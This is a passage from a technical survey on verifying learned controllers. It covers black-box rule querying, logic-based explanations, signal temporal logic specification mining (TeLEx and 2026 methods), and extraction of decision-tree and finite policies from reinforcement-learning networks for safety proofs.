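The value of m depends on k, which the user of the binary search has to guess. Suppose the user guesses 3, but the car brakes only when six conditions all hold. A random input satisfies all six one time in 64, so there is about a 56% chance (0.984³⁷) that all 37 samples miss and the algorithm reports that the car never brakes. Rules that apply only under rare combinations of conditions are the easiest to miss, and they may be the most important in a safety analysis.

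The samples also have to be uniform over the predicates. Jha and colleagues say they assume this only to estimate the chance of finding the right formula, not to describe how people will use the system. That is reasonable, because a formula that is exactly right is right under any distribution. But recorded driving can't replace the uniform samples. On real roads rain and wet surfaces go together, so a recording contains very few dry roads in the rain, and the calculation would no longer hold.

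Someone must therefore be able to construct an input for any combination of truth values. This is easy on a map, where one can add or remove obstacles, but it may be impossible for quantities such as distance. Suppose the vocabulary contains "gap under 10 metres", "gap under 20 metres" and "gap under 30 metres". A car at 5 metres satisfies all three, and a car at 35 metres satisfies none. The input halfway between them would have to be under 10 metres away but not under 20. The digit study seems to have the same problem. A 28 × 28 image has only 49 non-overlapping 4 × 4 blocks, so 576 predicates about such blocks must involve overlaps, and one block can't be dark while another that shares pixels with it is clear. For camera images, defining the predicates is itself difficult, a problem that belongs with contracts for perception networks.

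Finally, the predicates must determine the label, and the same input must always produce the same output. If the vocabulary lacks an important predicate, two inputs may satisfy the same relevant predicates but have different labels. The method can then report that no formula fits. It can also find a wrong formula that fits every example so far, which Jha and colleagues consider very unlikely. Random variation in the output is more damaging, since one wrong label during the halving can lead the search to an irrelevant predicate. Jha and colleagues left such noisy oracles to future work, and Jha still listed them as future work in 2019.

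### Explanations computed from the model

The 2021 tutorial by Ignatiev, Marques-Silva and colleagues belongs to a separate line of research that computes explanations from the model with a logical solver. *Logic-Based Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Marques-Silva, 2024) dates the field from about 2018. *Efficient & Correct Predictive Equivalence for Decision Trees* (2025) lists Shih, Ignatiev, Darwiche and Marques-Silva among those who published on it by 2020. Marques-Silva looks for a rule of the form "if these features have these values, the model predicts this class". The condition must guarantee the prediction and be irreducible, meaning that dropping any part of it would lose the guarantee.

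Such a condition is usually called an abductive explanation. For an input x, it is a set S of features such that every permitted input x′ with the same values as x on S receives the same class as x. A contrastive explanation is a smallest set of features whose change can alter the class. If the rule is x₁ ∨ x₂ and both are true, then {x₁} and {x₂} are each abductive explanations, and {x₁, x₂} is the contrastive one. *Interpretable and Explainable Surrogate Modeling for Simulations* (2026) explains that, in general, each abductive explanation is a minimal set that shares a feature with every contrastive one, and vice versa. Solvers use this relationship to list explanations of both kinds.

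A simple algorithm for finding an explanation starts with every feature fixed and tries to free them one by one. Each time, a verifier checks whether any change to the free features could alter the class, and if so, the feature is fixed again as part of the explanation. *Space Explanations of Neural Network Classification* (2025) notes that VeriX, a leading tool of this type, makes one query per feature, or 784 for an MNIST digit. Polynomial-time algorithms exist for decision trees, but the problem is NP-hard for tree ensembles, and for neural networks each query can take exponential time.

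De Palma, Dolcetti and Urban (2025), in *Faster Verified Explanations for Neural Networks*, measured how long explanations take to compute. On networks with 20 to 100 activations (units that apply the nonlinear function), their algorithm took an average of 14 to 48 seconds per image, compared with about 3 to 11 minutes for a feature-by-feature search. On a network with 230,000 activations, a standard explanation of one small colour photograph took more than 7 hours. The explanation contained 731 features on average. The verifier ran out of time on every one of them, so it had not shown that any mattered, but the standard definition includes such features in the explanation.

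De Palma and colleagues therefore keep the unresolved features separate and let them vary in later queries. This reduced the time to about 1.8 hours. Of the 733 features in the new explanations, 467 had an actual input change that altered the class, and 266 remained unresolved. These figures are averages over only three images.

*FAME* (Boumazouza, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2026) frees many features at once. Two features that are each harmless to free alone may change the class when freed together, so FAME computes linear bounds on how much each other class's score could gain on the predicted class's, and gives every feature a worst-case contribution. Freeing several features together can't change the class if their contributions add up to less than the predicted class's lead. On a traffic-sign network, this took 7.4 seconds and left 322 features, compared with 185 seconds and 338 features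 for VeriX+, an improved version of VeriX. The resulting explanation is proved, but it may contain features that an exact solver could remove. Boumazouza and colleagues also report the first formal explanations for a ResNet, a deeper type of image classifier, on small photographs.

These results also suggest that the networks' decisions are not sparse in single pixels. On the smallest digit network, with 20 activations, the explanations contained 71 of the 784 pixels on average. Every pixel in an irreducible explanation can affect the class, so if each predicate described a single pixel, k would be at least 71 for an image with an explanation of that size. The querying method would then need more than 2⁷¹ samples for each check. It can succeed on images only with much coarser predicates, so that a handful of them determine the decision.

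The solver's guarantee is stronger because it covers every permitted input and doesn't depend on sampling or a confidence level. But it is also narrower, because in these experiments each free pixel could change only slightly from its value in one particular image. Jha and colleagues' formula would apply to every map or road scene that the vocabulary can describe, if the search had found the right formula.

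One way to combine the methods is to find a short rule by querying and then have a verifier try to prove it over a stated range of inputs. Jha and colleagues said in 2018 that they were working on combining querying with white-box analysis of neural networks.

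## Learning temporal-logic formulas from recorded behaviour

The querying method requires running the component on chosen inputs, including rare and dangerous ones, but engineers often have only logs of past drives. A Boolean rule also describes a single decision, while most requirements on a car concern how its speed and distance change over several seconds. Specification mining infers formulas about such changes from recordings, called traces. For cyber-physical systems, the formulas are usually in signal temporal logic (STL).

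### Templates with unknown numbers

In the most common form of mining, the user writes a template, an STL formula in which some thresholds or time bounds are unknown. The user thereby decides which signals matter and how they relate, and an algorithm finds the numbers. In TeLEx, Jha and colleagues use the template

|angle| ≥ 0.2 ⇒ F[0,6] (speed ≤ α)

which means that a car that has started to turn slows to α or below within 6 seconds. Their example trace is:

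| Time (s) | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steering angle | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.35 | 0.4 |
| Speed | 15 | 14 | 12 | 10 | 8 |

The turn starts at 2 seconds, and the lowest speed in the next 6 seconds is 8. The template therefore holds for every α ≥ 8.

Suppose the 6 seconds were unknown too. The trace would then satisfy "12 or below within 2 seconds", "10 or below within 4 seconds" and "8 or below within 6 seconds", along with every looser combination. *Survey on mining signal temporal logic specifications* (Bartocci, Mateis and colleagues, 2022) calls the set of all parameter values for which a trace satisfies the formula the validity domain. To compute this set exactly, an algorithm joins the samples with straight lines, writes the formula as a statement about all or some points in time, and uses a solver to remove the time variables, leaving inequalities over only the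 parameters. The computation required grows exponentially with the size of the formula.

Another method needs less computation because raising α or lengthening the window can only make the template easier to satisfy. If the trace satisfies "11 or below within 4 seconds", it also satisfies every formula with a higher speed and a longer window, so one check settles a rectangle of parameter values. The trace violates "9 or below within 4 seconds", which rules out every lower speed combined with a window of 4 seconds or less. Repeated checks shrink the undecided region until it is as small as the user wants. This doesn't work for templates such as "gap above p and speed below p", where raising p makes the first part harder to satisfy and the second easier.

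The validity domain still contains far more formulas than anyone can use, and the user has to pick one.

### Why maximising robustness gives empty formulas

An obvious way to choose is to take the formula that the trace satisfies with the highest robustness. At the start of the turn, the robustness of F[0,6] (speed ≤ α) is α − 8. The bound 8, which describes the car's behaviour exactly, scores 0. The bound 10 scores 2, and the bound 1000 scores 992. Maximising robustness thus selects the loosest formula on offer, which is true of every car ever built. (Jha and colleagues print these scores for time 0, where the angle is only 0.1 and the implication holds whatever α is. They are correct for the start of the turn.)

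The problem arises because all the traces show acceptable behaviour. If some showed unacceptable behaviour, a bound of 1000 would fail to exclude them. But a carmaker can't record crashes that haven't happened, and it can't deliberately cause them on a road.

Jha and colleagues instead look for a tight formula. A formula is ε-tight if every trace satisfies it and a change of at most ε in its parameters would make at least one trace violate it. Minimising the absolute value of the robustness would roughly achieve this, but the absolute value has a kink at zero, where the best answer lies, which causes trouble for gradient-based optimisers. It also treats slight satisfaction and slight violation alike. For example, the bound 7.99 gets a nearly perfect score of 0.01, although the trace violates it.

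### A score that rewards tightness

TeLEx replaces the robustness r of each predicate with the score

θ(r) = 1/(r + e^(−βr)) − e^(−r)

where β is at least 1 and sets how sharp the peak is. With β = 10, the turning car gives these values:

| Bound α | Robustness r | Score θ(r) |
|---|---|---|
| 7.9 | −0.1 | −0.72 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |
| 8.2 | 0.2 | 2.16 |
| 9 | 1 | 0.63 |
| 16 | 8 | 0.12 |

The score is negative when the trace violates the predicate, rises steeply once the trace satisfies it, and then declines as the bound loosens. It peaks at r ≈ 0.24, so an optimiser would return a bound of about 8.24. Raising β to 20 moves the peak to about 0.15, but very large values of β make the calculation numerically unstable.

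TeLEx gives "and" the smaller of its two parts' scores and "or" the larger, as ordinary robustness does. For the temporal operators, the score must also favour tight windows, which are long for "globally" and short for "eventually". TeLEx therefore multiplies the lowest score in a "globally" window by 2/(1 + e^(−γ(b−a+1))), which grows with the window's length b − a, and the highest score in an "eventually" window by 2/(1 + e^(γ(b−a+1))), which shrinks as the window lengthens. With γ = 0.01, lengthening a window from 6 to 100 time units raises the factor for "globally" from 1.03 to 1.47 and lowers the factor for "eventually" from 0.97 to 0.53. "Until" uses the growing factor unless the user prefers short windows. A higher γ favours tight windows and a higher β favours tight thresholds, so these two settings determine which of the three descriptions of the turning car the user gets.

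For "eventually", the printed definition can score a loose bound as highly as a tight one. It takes the highest θ at any time in the window, and θ is highest when the slack is 0.24. A bound of 12.24 has that slack at the sample with speed 12, and a bound of 8.24 has it at the sample with speed 8, so the two bounds tie. The user can still tell them apart by their ordinary robustness, which is 4.24 for the loose bound and 0.24 for the tight one. Jha and colleagues report the ordinary robustness of the formulas they learned from a real car, and it never exceeds 0.005.

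### What TeLEx learned

The first benchmark tested how many parameters the method can handle. The signal was t·sin(t²), which oscillates faster and more widely over time. The templates contained parameters for an upper and a lower bound on the signal in each one-second interval, and the largest template had 24 parameters. Jha and colleagues ran the method ten times on each template, and the bounds were tight every time, with robustness between 0.02 and 0.12.

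They then repeated the experiment with differential evolution, an optimiser that does not use slopes. Following the slope was 30 to 100 times faster, and differential evolution failed to finish within an hour on templates with more than 18 parameters. The speed-up shows the benefit of a smooth score within TeLEx, not an advantage over other mining tools. The correct answer in this benchmark is the highest and lowest value in each interval, which a program could find in one pass through the signal. Optimisation is more useful when thresholds and time bounds trade off against each other.

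In the second benchmark, two simulated agents patrolled a 10 × 10 grid and each moved towards the nearest intruder, with at most two intruders present at a time. From 1,000 steps, TeLEx learned formulas stating that the agents dealt with every intruder within 39.001 steps and always stayed at least 4.998 apart. No one had programmed the agents to keep their distance, so mining can reveal unplanned regularities that designers might want to prove or rely on.

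The third benchmark used 221 seconds of driving data (13,205 samples) from an instrumented Lincoln MKZ, taken from the public recordings that also appear in the TRINITY slides.

| Condition | Learned conclusion | Running time |
|---|---|---|
| Steering angle beyond ±0.2 | Speed ≤ 22.01 | 8.64 s |
| Steering torque beyond ±1.6 | Speed ≤ 23.64 | 10.12 s |
| Angle ≥ 0.06 | Torque ≥ −1.06 | 7.30 s |
| Angle ≤ −0.06 | Torque ≤ 1.25 | 5.00 s |
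| Torque ≤ 0 | Angle ≤ 0.01 within 0.12 s | 46.59 s |

The two formulas in the middle rule out late, sharp corrections in the opposite direction to a turn. Jha and colleagues suggest extracting such relations from good human driving and enforcing them on an autonomous car, or comparing the formulas of competing systems. People had already done much of the work by choosing every condition and limiting the search to a range, such as 15 to 25 for the speed in a turn.

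In the 2019 journal version, Jha and colleagues reduce this dependence on the user by also learning the structure of the formula. The extended method builds complex formulas from simpler ones, guided by the robustness of the parts.

### Mining with a simulator

If engineers have a simulator, they can test a mined formula instead of hoping that the recordings were representative. Jin and colleagues, at Toyota and Berkeley, developed a method that alternates between mining and falsification. As Bartocci and colleagues describe it, each round has three steps:

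1. Fit the template to the traces collected so far.
2. Run a falsifier on the simulated system to look for a violation of the fitted formula.
3. If the falsifier finds one, add the violating trace to the collection and go back to step 1. Otherwise, return the formula.

For the turning car, the loop might start from "8 or below within 6 seconds". The falsifier could find a case where the car enters a shallow bend faster and only slows to 11. The next candidate would have a bound of 11, and the search would continue. An early version of the approach handled one unknown parameter. Jin and colleagues extended it to any number, provided that changing each parameter in one direction always makes the formula easier to satisfy.

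The result is better supported than a formula fitted only to old recordings, because an adversarial search has looked for counterexamples to it. It is still not a proof, and it depends on the simulator. Few research groups seem to work this way. Fan and Kong's *Survey of Signal Temporal Logic Specification Mining* covers 14 papers published since 2020, and classifies 12 as learning from a fixed set of recordings and only two as actively generating new behaviour.

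### Learning from labelled traces

When each trace is labelled good or bad, the aim is to find a formula that the good traces satisfy and the bad ones violate. The formula "true" then becomes a poor answer because it accepts every trace.

One approach is to grow a decision tree that tests a short STL formula at each node. The user supplies simple templates, such as "globally x ≤ s" or "eventually x stays below s for a while". At each node, the algorithm picks the template, threshold and time window that best separate good traces from bad. Traces that satisfy the formula go down one branch and the rest go down the other. The algorithm repeats this on each branch until the branch contains mostly one class or the tree reaches its maximum depth.

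The tree then becomes a single formula. If a node asks φ, the formula for the tree below it is

(φ ∧ left) ∨ (¬φ ∧ right)

where "left" and "right" are the formulas for its two subtrees. Suppose the root asks whether a car slows to 2 m/s within 3 seconds and labels the trace good if it does. If not, the next node asks whether the gap stays above 20 metres, labelling the trace good if it does and bad otherwise. The result simplifies to "the car slows to 2 m/s within 3 seconds, or the gap stays above 20 metres". Large trees can fit accidents of the training data, so a pruning step trades some accuracy for a smaller formula.

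The decision-tree method has examples of both classes and uses robustness to place its thresholds well away from both, which makes the classifier less sensitive to small differences in new data. TeLEx, which has examples of only one class, must keep its thresholds close to them.

In some of the uses that Fan and Kong list, an input signal is automatically labelled good if the system's output meets a requirement. A 2020 study used this idea to identify throttle conditions that prevent excessive engine and vehicle speed. The learned formula describes the inputs under which the component works, which is what the assumption of a contract should state. Because the classifier can make mistakes, engineers would have to verify the assumption before using it in a proof.

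Neural networks offer another way to find the numbers in a formula. Bartocci and colleagues describe stlcg, a tool that lays out the robustness calculation as a network in which each unit computes "and", "globally" or another operator from the values below it. Standard training software can then adjust the thresholds as it would any network's weights. The trained network is itself an STL formula, so it needs no separate extraction step and loses no fidelity. At the time of the survey, stlcg could learn thresholds but not time bounds. Fan and Kong list a 2023 time-series classifier that is built as a symbolic neural network and doesn't need a template.

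If the traces have no labels, an algorithm can group similar traces and learn a formula for each group, or it can look for a formula that nearly all traces satisfy and treat the exceptions as anomalies. The second method assumes that abnormal behaviour is rare and looks different from normal behaviour. If most traces contained the same mistake, the algorithm would learn it as normal behaviour.

### Inferring a task from demonstrations

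A demonstration is a trace of someone attempting a task. The researcher wants a formula that specifies that task, such as the fire-and-charger task in the TRINITY slides. This formula is closer to a requirement than one that describes recorded driving, because it states what the demonstrator meant to achieve.

Work in this area mostly uses linear temporal logic, with yes-or-no propositions such as "the agent is on a fire square". Vazquez-Chanlatte and colleagues (2018) learned such formulas from demonstrations. Their search first has to order the candidate formulas by which ones imply which others, according to *Learning Interpretable Temporal Properties from Positive Examples Only* by Roy, Gaglione and colleagues. This step could become a bottleneck in a search of the full logic. A different method, from 2017, looks for short formulas that distinguish the demonstrations from random behaviour,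 and it needs a model of the environment to generate the random behaviour.

Roy and colleagues learn from successful demonstrations alone, without a model or failed attempts. As with TeLEx, the risk is a trivial formula, because the shortest formula that fits any set of successes is "true". Asking for the most restrictive formula instead produces a long one that accepts only the given demonstrations. To balance the two criteria, the user sets a maximum size, and the algorithm finds a formula within that limit that fits the demonstrations. No other fitting formula within the limit allows strictly less behaviour. Several formulas may qualify, and the algorithm returns one of them.

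The method proposes a formula, then repeatedly uses a solver to look for a more restrictive one that still fits the recorded behaviour, until none exists. One version guides the search only with artificial counterexamples. Another also encodes part of the comparison between formulas directly for the solver, and was about three times as fast on average.

### Limits on learning

More computing power cannot remove all of the difficulty. Gold proved in 1967 that, for a broad range of languages, no method can be certain to converge on the correct one from positive examples alone. Roy and colleagues note that this result covers both finite automata and the temporal formulas they study. Positive examples never contradict a guess that allows too much. If the true rule is "never enter a fire square" and the learner guesses "anything goes", every successful demonstration is consistent with both.

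Learning becomes easier when the examples are drawn at random in a known way. Jha and colleagues cite Horning's 1969 result that, for grammars whose rules have probabilities attached, a learner can converge on the correct grammar with probability one if the examples are random samples from it. Missing behaviour then counts as evidence, because a common behaviour would probably have appeared in the samples. A test fleet that drives only in good weather doesn't meet this sampling condition for a car sold everywhere.

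Some formula in untimed logic always separates the positive examples from the negative ones if no trace has both labels, because a formula can list the positive traces. Such a list would be useless on new data, so researchers look for the smallest formula that fits. A common method fixes the number of operators and propositions, represents every formula of that size with Boolean variables, and uses a solver to find one that agrees with all the labels. If none exists, the method tries the next size. The number of possible formulas grows exponentially with size, so the search soon takes up most of the computation.

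### Work from 2026

Three papers from 2026 extend mining to events with exact timing, to numerical variables, and to recordings that contain errors.

Untimed learners fail when a good trace and a bad trace contain the same events in the same order. Ho, Krishna and Madnani (2026), in *On Synthesis of Metric Interval Temporal Logics*, give the example of a scheduler that completes a job 3.5 time units after its release in one trace and 12.5 units after it in another. Only the second misses the deadline. Their method finds two events whose delay falls on different sides of a whole number in the two traces, such as 4 here, and creates a new proposition such as "the job finishes within 4 time units". It adds propositions until every good trace differs from every bad one even when the delays are ignored. BOLT, an existing untimed learner, then learns a formula from the traces with these propositions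 added.

Ho and colleagues prove that the method is complete. If any timed automaton, a state machine with clocks, can separate the two sets of traces, the method will find a formula that does so too. Their bound on the running time is

O((N + 2^P) · N⁴ · ℓ⁴)

where N is the number of traces in the larger set, ℓ is the length of the longest trace and P is the number of propositions, including the added ones. This bound covers the conversion and not BOLT's own search.

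On a small timed automaton with up to 15 traces of each kind, the whole process took at most 0.7 seconds. A railway crossing controller was the harder test. With short traces, the method recovered time limits of 2, 3, 7 and 12, which match the controller's. The best formula correctly classified 94.48% of 10,000 unseen traces. The formulas were hard to read, with about 37 operators on average. BOLT timed out with 300 traces of each kind unless an extra step reduced the number of propositions. That step allowed it to handle 600 of each kind, but lowered the accuracy and made the formulas longer.

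Kouteili, Fishell and colleagues (2026), in *Mining Beyond the Bools*, also learn how variables change. For each variable at each step, a solver looks for a function that produces the new value, and the algorithm merges these functions when one can replace several. For example, it learns "add one" from the sequence 0, 1, 2, 3. The miner can then use statements such as "x increases by one" or "the player is on the same square as a hole" as propositions.

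They tested the method on simple games by turning the mined formulas into controllers. In FrozenLake, a player must cross a grid without stepping into holes. Controllers based on 12 successful and 12 failed runs won on all 50 unseen boards. Three methods that imitate successful play, including a neural network, won on 32 to 42 boards after 1,000 demonstrations, even when the demonstrations came from varied boards. The comparison isn't quite even, because the imitation methods were given no failed runs. However, they were given the list of possible moves, which the miner had to infer.

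In CliffWalking, a game in which the player must walk around a cliff, the mined controller won on only 17 of 50 new boards when all the training runs came from one board. Increasing the number of runs from 4 to 20 of each kind made no difference. With training runs from varied boards, the controller won on all 50, even with the smallest sample. The formula mined from the single board was correct for that board, but it described a cliff one square high. For a learned component in a car, variety in the recordings may likewise matter more than their number.

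Recordings can also be wrong. For example, a faulty sensor might miss an obstacle. Earlier methods could tolerate some wrong labels but not errors in the traces themselves. In *Learning Linear Temporal Specifications from Demonstrations with Uncertainty*, Fahim, Lagoa and Meira-Góes (2026) let the user state how many true-or-false values in each trace may be wrong. The formula must then agree with the trace's label for at least one version of the trace within that number of changes. They report that when traces contain errors, their method recovers formulas closer to the true ones than a leading existing method does.

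The number of candidate traces grows fast. A trace with 5 propositions and 20 steps has 100 values, so allowing up to two errors gives 5,051 candidates. The approach suits occasional errors better than persistent ones, such as those from a miscalibrated speedometer, which could give a wrong value at every step. It could also treat a real violation as a recording error if changing one or two values would remove it.

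### From recordings to claims about the system

A formula from TeLEx holds on every trace it was fitted to, whereas a formula from a classifier may fail on some of its training traces, because decision trees allow some errors for the sake of simplicity. Neither kind of formula is certain to hold on the next drive.

Suppose a tight formula has one threshold, set to the highest value seen in n independent drives under the same conditions. The next such drive is as likely as any of the others to have the highest value of all n + 1, so it will break the formula with probability 1/(n + 1). With 99 drives, this is 1%. The Lincoln formulas come from a single drive, so a second drive like it would have about an even chance of exceeding 22.01 in a turn.

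New data are better evidence for a formula than the data used to fit it. If engineers fix the formula and then record 300 independent drives without a violation, they can be 95% confident that fewer than 1% of such drives violate it, because with a violation rate of 1%, 300 drives would all be free of violations only about 5% of the time (0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 0.049). Simulated drives are cheaper, but Nesterini (2025) points out in *Specification Mining for Cyber-Physical Systems* that guarantees from simulation are statistical and apply to the model rather than to the deployed system.

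Kouteili and colleagues show that a formula can fit its traces and still be wrong. From two successful and two failed runs of FrozenLake, their miner learned the safety rule "never move up". The rule separated the four runs perfectly, but a controller built from it walked straight down into a hole. With that failure added, the miner learned to avoid two of the three holes, and the next controller fell into the third. The miner learned the correct rule only after this second failure. The failures were harmless in a game, but on a road the search for failures has to take place in a simulator or in a proof.

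It also matters which signals the formula relates. "The car slows to 8 within 6 seconds of starting a turn" describes the controller, the car and the roads together, so it may stop being true on a steeper road even if the network hasn't changed. A better candidate for a contract is a formula that relates the network's inputs to its outputs, for example that the braking command reaches a certain force within half a second of the gap falling below 20 metres. Mining can supply the numbers for that contract, but engineers must still prove that the network satisfies it for every permitted input before using it as a premise in a safety proof.

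## Extracting decision trees and automata from control policies

A mined formula describes only part of a controller's behaviour. Engineers can also copy the whole control policy into a decision tree, table or automaton that a solver can read. The policy is the function that takes the current state (such as the gap and the speed) and returns an action. If the car runs the copy instead of the network, a proof about the copy applies to the actual controller. Copying errors may reduce performance, but they can't invalidate the proof. If the network stays in control, the proof also needs a bound on how far the network and the copy can differ.

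### Imitating a network with a tree

A decision tree for control compares one variable with a threshold at each inner node, such as whether the gap is below 20 metres, and gives an action at each leaf. The states that lead to the same leaf form a box, which a solver can represent with a few inequalities.

The simplest way to copy a network is to record it driving and fit a tree to the recorded states and actions. But a small error by the tree can take the car into states that the network never visited, where the tree has no examples to follow. An older method, DAGGER, avoids this by running the tree and labelling the states it visits with the network's choices. Bastani, Pu and Solar-Lezama (2018), in *Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction*, extended DAGGER to take account of how much a wrong action costs. Their method, VIPER, has four steps:

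1. Run the network and record each state it visits and the action it takes there.
2. Draw a training set from all the records so far, picking states with probability proportional to their weight, and fit a tree to it.
3. Run the new tree. Record the states it visits, but label each with the action the network would have taken.
4. Add these records to the collection and return to step 2. After a fixed number of rounds, keep the best tree.

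The weight of a state s is

w(s) = V(s) − minₐ Q(s, a)

where Q(s, a) is the total future reward if the car takes action a in state s and the network chooses every later action. V(s) is the total if the network chooses the first action too. The weight is therefore the cost of the worst possible action.

Suppose that, far from an obstacle, coasting leads to a total reward of 9.5 and braking to 9, so the weight is the difference, 0.5. Close to the obstacle, braking leads to 9 and accelerating to −91, so the weight is 100. VIPER therefore picks the second state 200 times as often, and more of the tree's limited number of nodes go to states where a wrong action loses a lot of reward.

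Some training methods produce action probabilities instead of Q-values. VIPER then uses the logarithm of each probability as Q, so the weight measures how strongly the network favors its chosen action. If the network is overconfident, this weight may not match how much a mistake would reduce the total reward.

Bastani and colleagues use the example of an agent in a corridor to show why the rate of agreement is a poor guide. The best policy goes left and turns off just before the end to collect a large reward. A policy that always goes left differs from it in only one place, but misses the turn and gets nothing. A policy that always goes right differs almost everywhere, but collects a nearly as large reward at the other end. Judged only by agreement with the best policy, always going left would rank above always going right.

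They also prove a bound on the reward a copy can lose over T steps. The bound grows in proportion to T if the copy is accurate in the states where mistakes lose the most reward, whereas DAGGER's bound can grow with T². However, the proof requires a convex loss function, which decision trees don't have, so the bound doesn't apply to VIPER.

### What the first trees could prove

| Task | Nodes in tree | Network's reward | Tree's reward | Property checked |
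|---|---|---|---|---|
| Atari Pong | 769 | 21 | 21 | Robustness at five states |
| Simplified Pong | 31 | 250 | 250 | Never loses |
| Cart-pole | 3 | 200 | 200 | Pole stays up for 10 steps |
| Half-cheetah, a simulated running robot | 9,757 | 4,189 | 4,014 | None |

The trees matched the network's reward on the first three tasks and earned about 4% less on the last. The weighting also kept the trees small, whereas DAGGER, which doesn't use it, needed 7,967 nodes to play Atari Pong perfectly.

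In the simplified Pong, a ball bounces around a frictionless box and a paddle at the bottom must never miss it. Linear inequalities describe every step exactly. Bastani and colleagues used the solver Z3 to search for a ball that starts in the upper half of the screen and fails to return there within 40 steps. If no such ball exists, every ball that starts in the upper half keeps returning there, so the paddle controlled by the tree never misses, however long the game lasts.

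Z3 found that if the ball started near the edge of the screen, the paddle oscillated and could miss it, although the tree had scored perfectly in testing. The network didn't have this fault, so the copying had introduced it. Adding one rule at the top of the tree or lengthening the paddle slightly removed the fault. With either change, Z3 proved in under 5 seconds that the tree never loses.

The result for cart-pole, where a cart must move right while balancing a pole, is weaker. The proof uses a linear approximation to the physics and covers only ten steps, or 0.2 seconds at the usual 0.02 seconds per step.

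Bastani and colleagues also report a provably stable cart-pole controller, meaning that the system settles at its goal. They made it by copying a conventional controller calculated from the equations of motion, because neither the neural network nor the tree copied from it was stable. The proof covers states within 0.03 of the goal and uses a polynomial approximation of the physics.

"Verifiable Reinforcement Learning via Policy Extraction" had no equations of motion for Atari Pong, so it measured how far a state could change before the decision tree's action changed. This took under 3 seconds for each of five states. Reluplex, a verifier for neural networks, took between 12 and 649 seconds on four of those states with a comparable network, and didn't finish the fifth within an hour.

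### Longer proofs and hidden failures

Z3's check covered only the moments at which the controller acts. A drone could leave its safe corridor and return between two such moments. *Safety Verification of Decision-Tree Policies in Continuous Time* (Schilling, Lukina and colleagues, 2023) covers the time in between by computing a sound enclosure. The algorithm moves a whole set of states through the tree. If the set lies entirely on one side of a node's threshold, it follows that branch; otherwise the algorithm splits the set and follows both branches. For each resulting set, the algorithm encloses all the motion up to the next control action, then repeats the process.

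In each control cycle, a set can split into as many parts as the tree has leaves. With three leaves, 25 cycles could produce about 850 billion sets, but in practice a set usually reaches only one leaf. Schilling and colleagues also prove that the general problem is undecidable over unlimited time, even if the action alone determines how the system moves.

Their conference slides show the cart-pole tree, which they extracted with VIPER and pruned by hand. It pushes the cart left if the pole's angle is at most −0.014 or its angular velocity is at most −0.201, and otherwise pushes right. They proved that the angle never exceeds 0.06. (The paper gives this limit in degrees, but the tree's thresholds suggest radians.) The result holds for unlimited time because the analysis eventually found only states that it had already covered.

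They also trained a 177-node tree on 500 samples from a network that flies a quadrotor, and proved that the quadrotor reaches its goal without leaving the corridor when the tree controls it. The paper gives the running time as 84 seconds in one place and 6.5 minutes in another. Both are far shorter than the time taken by an earlier proof about the network itself, which had to divide the starting states into 16 parts and took 10 to 59 minutes on each. The method could not verify a harder version of cart-pole in which the pole starts hanging down.

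König, Marton and colleagues (2026), in *VESPA*, tested whether a ten-step safety proof is good evidence of safety over longer runs. They extracted 21 decision trees for cart-pole with VIPER and could not prove any of them safe for 200 steps. Simulations from 100 million random starting states found failures in 20 of the 21. The three trees with the highest scores all passed the ten-step check. One of these three failed from only 12 of the 100 million starts, so a test of 1,000 runs would have about a 1 in 8,000 chance of revealing a failure.

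This is compatible with the unlimited-time proof, which concerned a different tree, one with five nodes, and covered only the pole's angle. König and colleagues also required the cart to stay on its track, but the five-node tree doesn't test the cart's position.

König and colleagues use failed proofs to repair trees. Their method traces each unsafe box back to the states that led to it, then starts half of the further training runs from those states. For this experiment they trained the trees directly instead of copying networks.

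| Measure | Before repair | After repair | Same retraining without the traced states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole: average steps proved safe | 63.8 | at least 92.7 | at least 85.2 |
| Cart-pole: average score out of 500 | 496 | 423 | 477 |
| Hill climb: runs with a full proof | 0 of 60 | 53 of 60 | 46 of 60 |
| Hill climb: average score | 84 | 92 | 92 |

In the hill climb, a car must rock back and forth to build enough speed to reach the top. The repair did not lower the score on this task, but it lowered the cart-pole score by about 15%. König and colleagues suggest that this drop occurred because the extra training stopped at step 200, while the score covers 500 steps. Much of the gain in proved steps came from retraining alone.

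Other researchers avoid the loss from imitating a network or seek better performance from trees of a given size. *Equivalent and Compact Representations of Neural Network Controllers With Decision Trees* (2023) converts a network exactly into a soft decision tree, whose nodes can test weighted combinations of variables. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) finds that VIPER's trees do not achieve the best trade-off between size and performance. *In Search of Trees* (Demirović, Schilling and Lukina, 2024) looks for a tree directly, without a network to imitate. *Safety Verification of Tree-Ensemble Policies via Predicate Abstraction* extends verification to policies that combine several trees.

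### Finite policies for temporal-logic model checking

A model checker can check temporal requirements such as "the car eventually reaches the top" by exploring every path through a finite set of states, but the state of a controlled physical system varies continuously. In *Efficient LTL Model Checking of Deep Reinforcement Learning Systems using Policy Extraction*, Jin, Wang and Zhang (2022) divide the state space into small boxes of equal size and give each box one action. To choose it, they run the network on five random states in the box and use the most common action if at least four agree, or sample again if not. If actions are continuous, they use the average.

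To build the finite model, they apply each box's action to the whole box, find the range of states that can result, and add a transition to every box that overlaps this range. The model contains every path the system can follow under the extracted policy, and possibly others, so a property proved for the model also holds for the system, but a failed check may be a false alarm.

| System | Requirement | Boxes | Result |
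|---|---|---|---|
| Car climbing a hill | Eventually reaches the top | 1.2 million | Proved |
| Pendulum | Angle always between −90° and 90° | 728 | Proved |
| Pendulum | Whenever the angle is negative, the angular velocity later becomes positive | 728 | Not proved |
| Cart on springs with a rotating arm | All four variables stay between −2 and 2 | 1 million | Proved for 24 steps |
| Four cars in a line | No collisions | 9,721 | Proved |

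Jin, Wang and Zhang attribute the failed check to the extra paths. For the cart on springs, they stopped at a million boxes to limit the running time.

The extracted policies scored about as well as the networks over 500 runs, and slightly better on two of the four systems. Because the method treats the network as a black box, enlarging its two layers from 16 to 200 units each barely changed the verification time for the hill-climbing car (2,567 versus 2,574 seconds).

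The main limitation is that each proof covers only a single box of starting states. For the hill-climbing car, the box spans positions from −0.5 to −0.4999, whereas König and colleagues' proofs cover every position from −0.6 to −0.4, a range 2,000 times as wide.

### Learning an automaton from queries

The policies above choose an action from the current state alone. A recurrent network also has a memory, an internal vector that it updates after each input, so its output can depend on earlier inputs. A natural surrogate for such a network is a finite automaton, which has a finite set of states and a rule for moving between them on each input.

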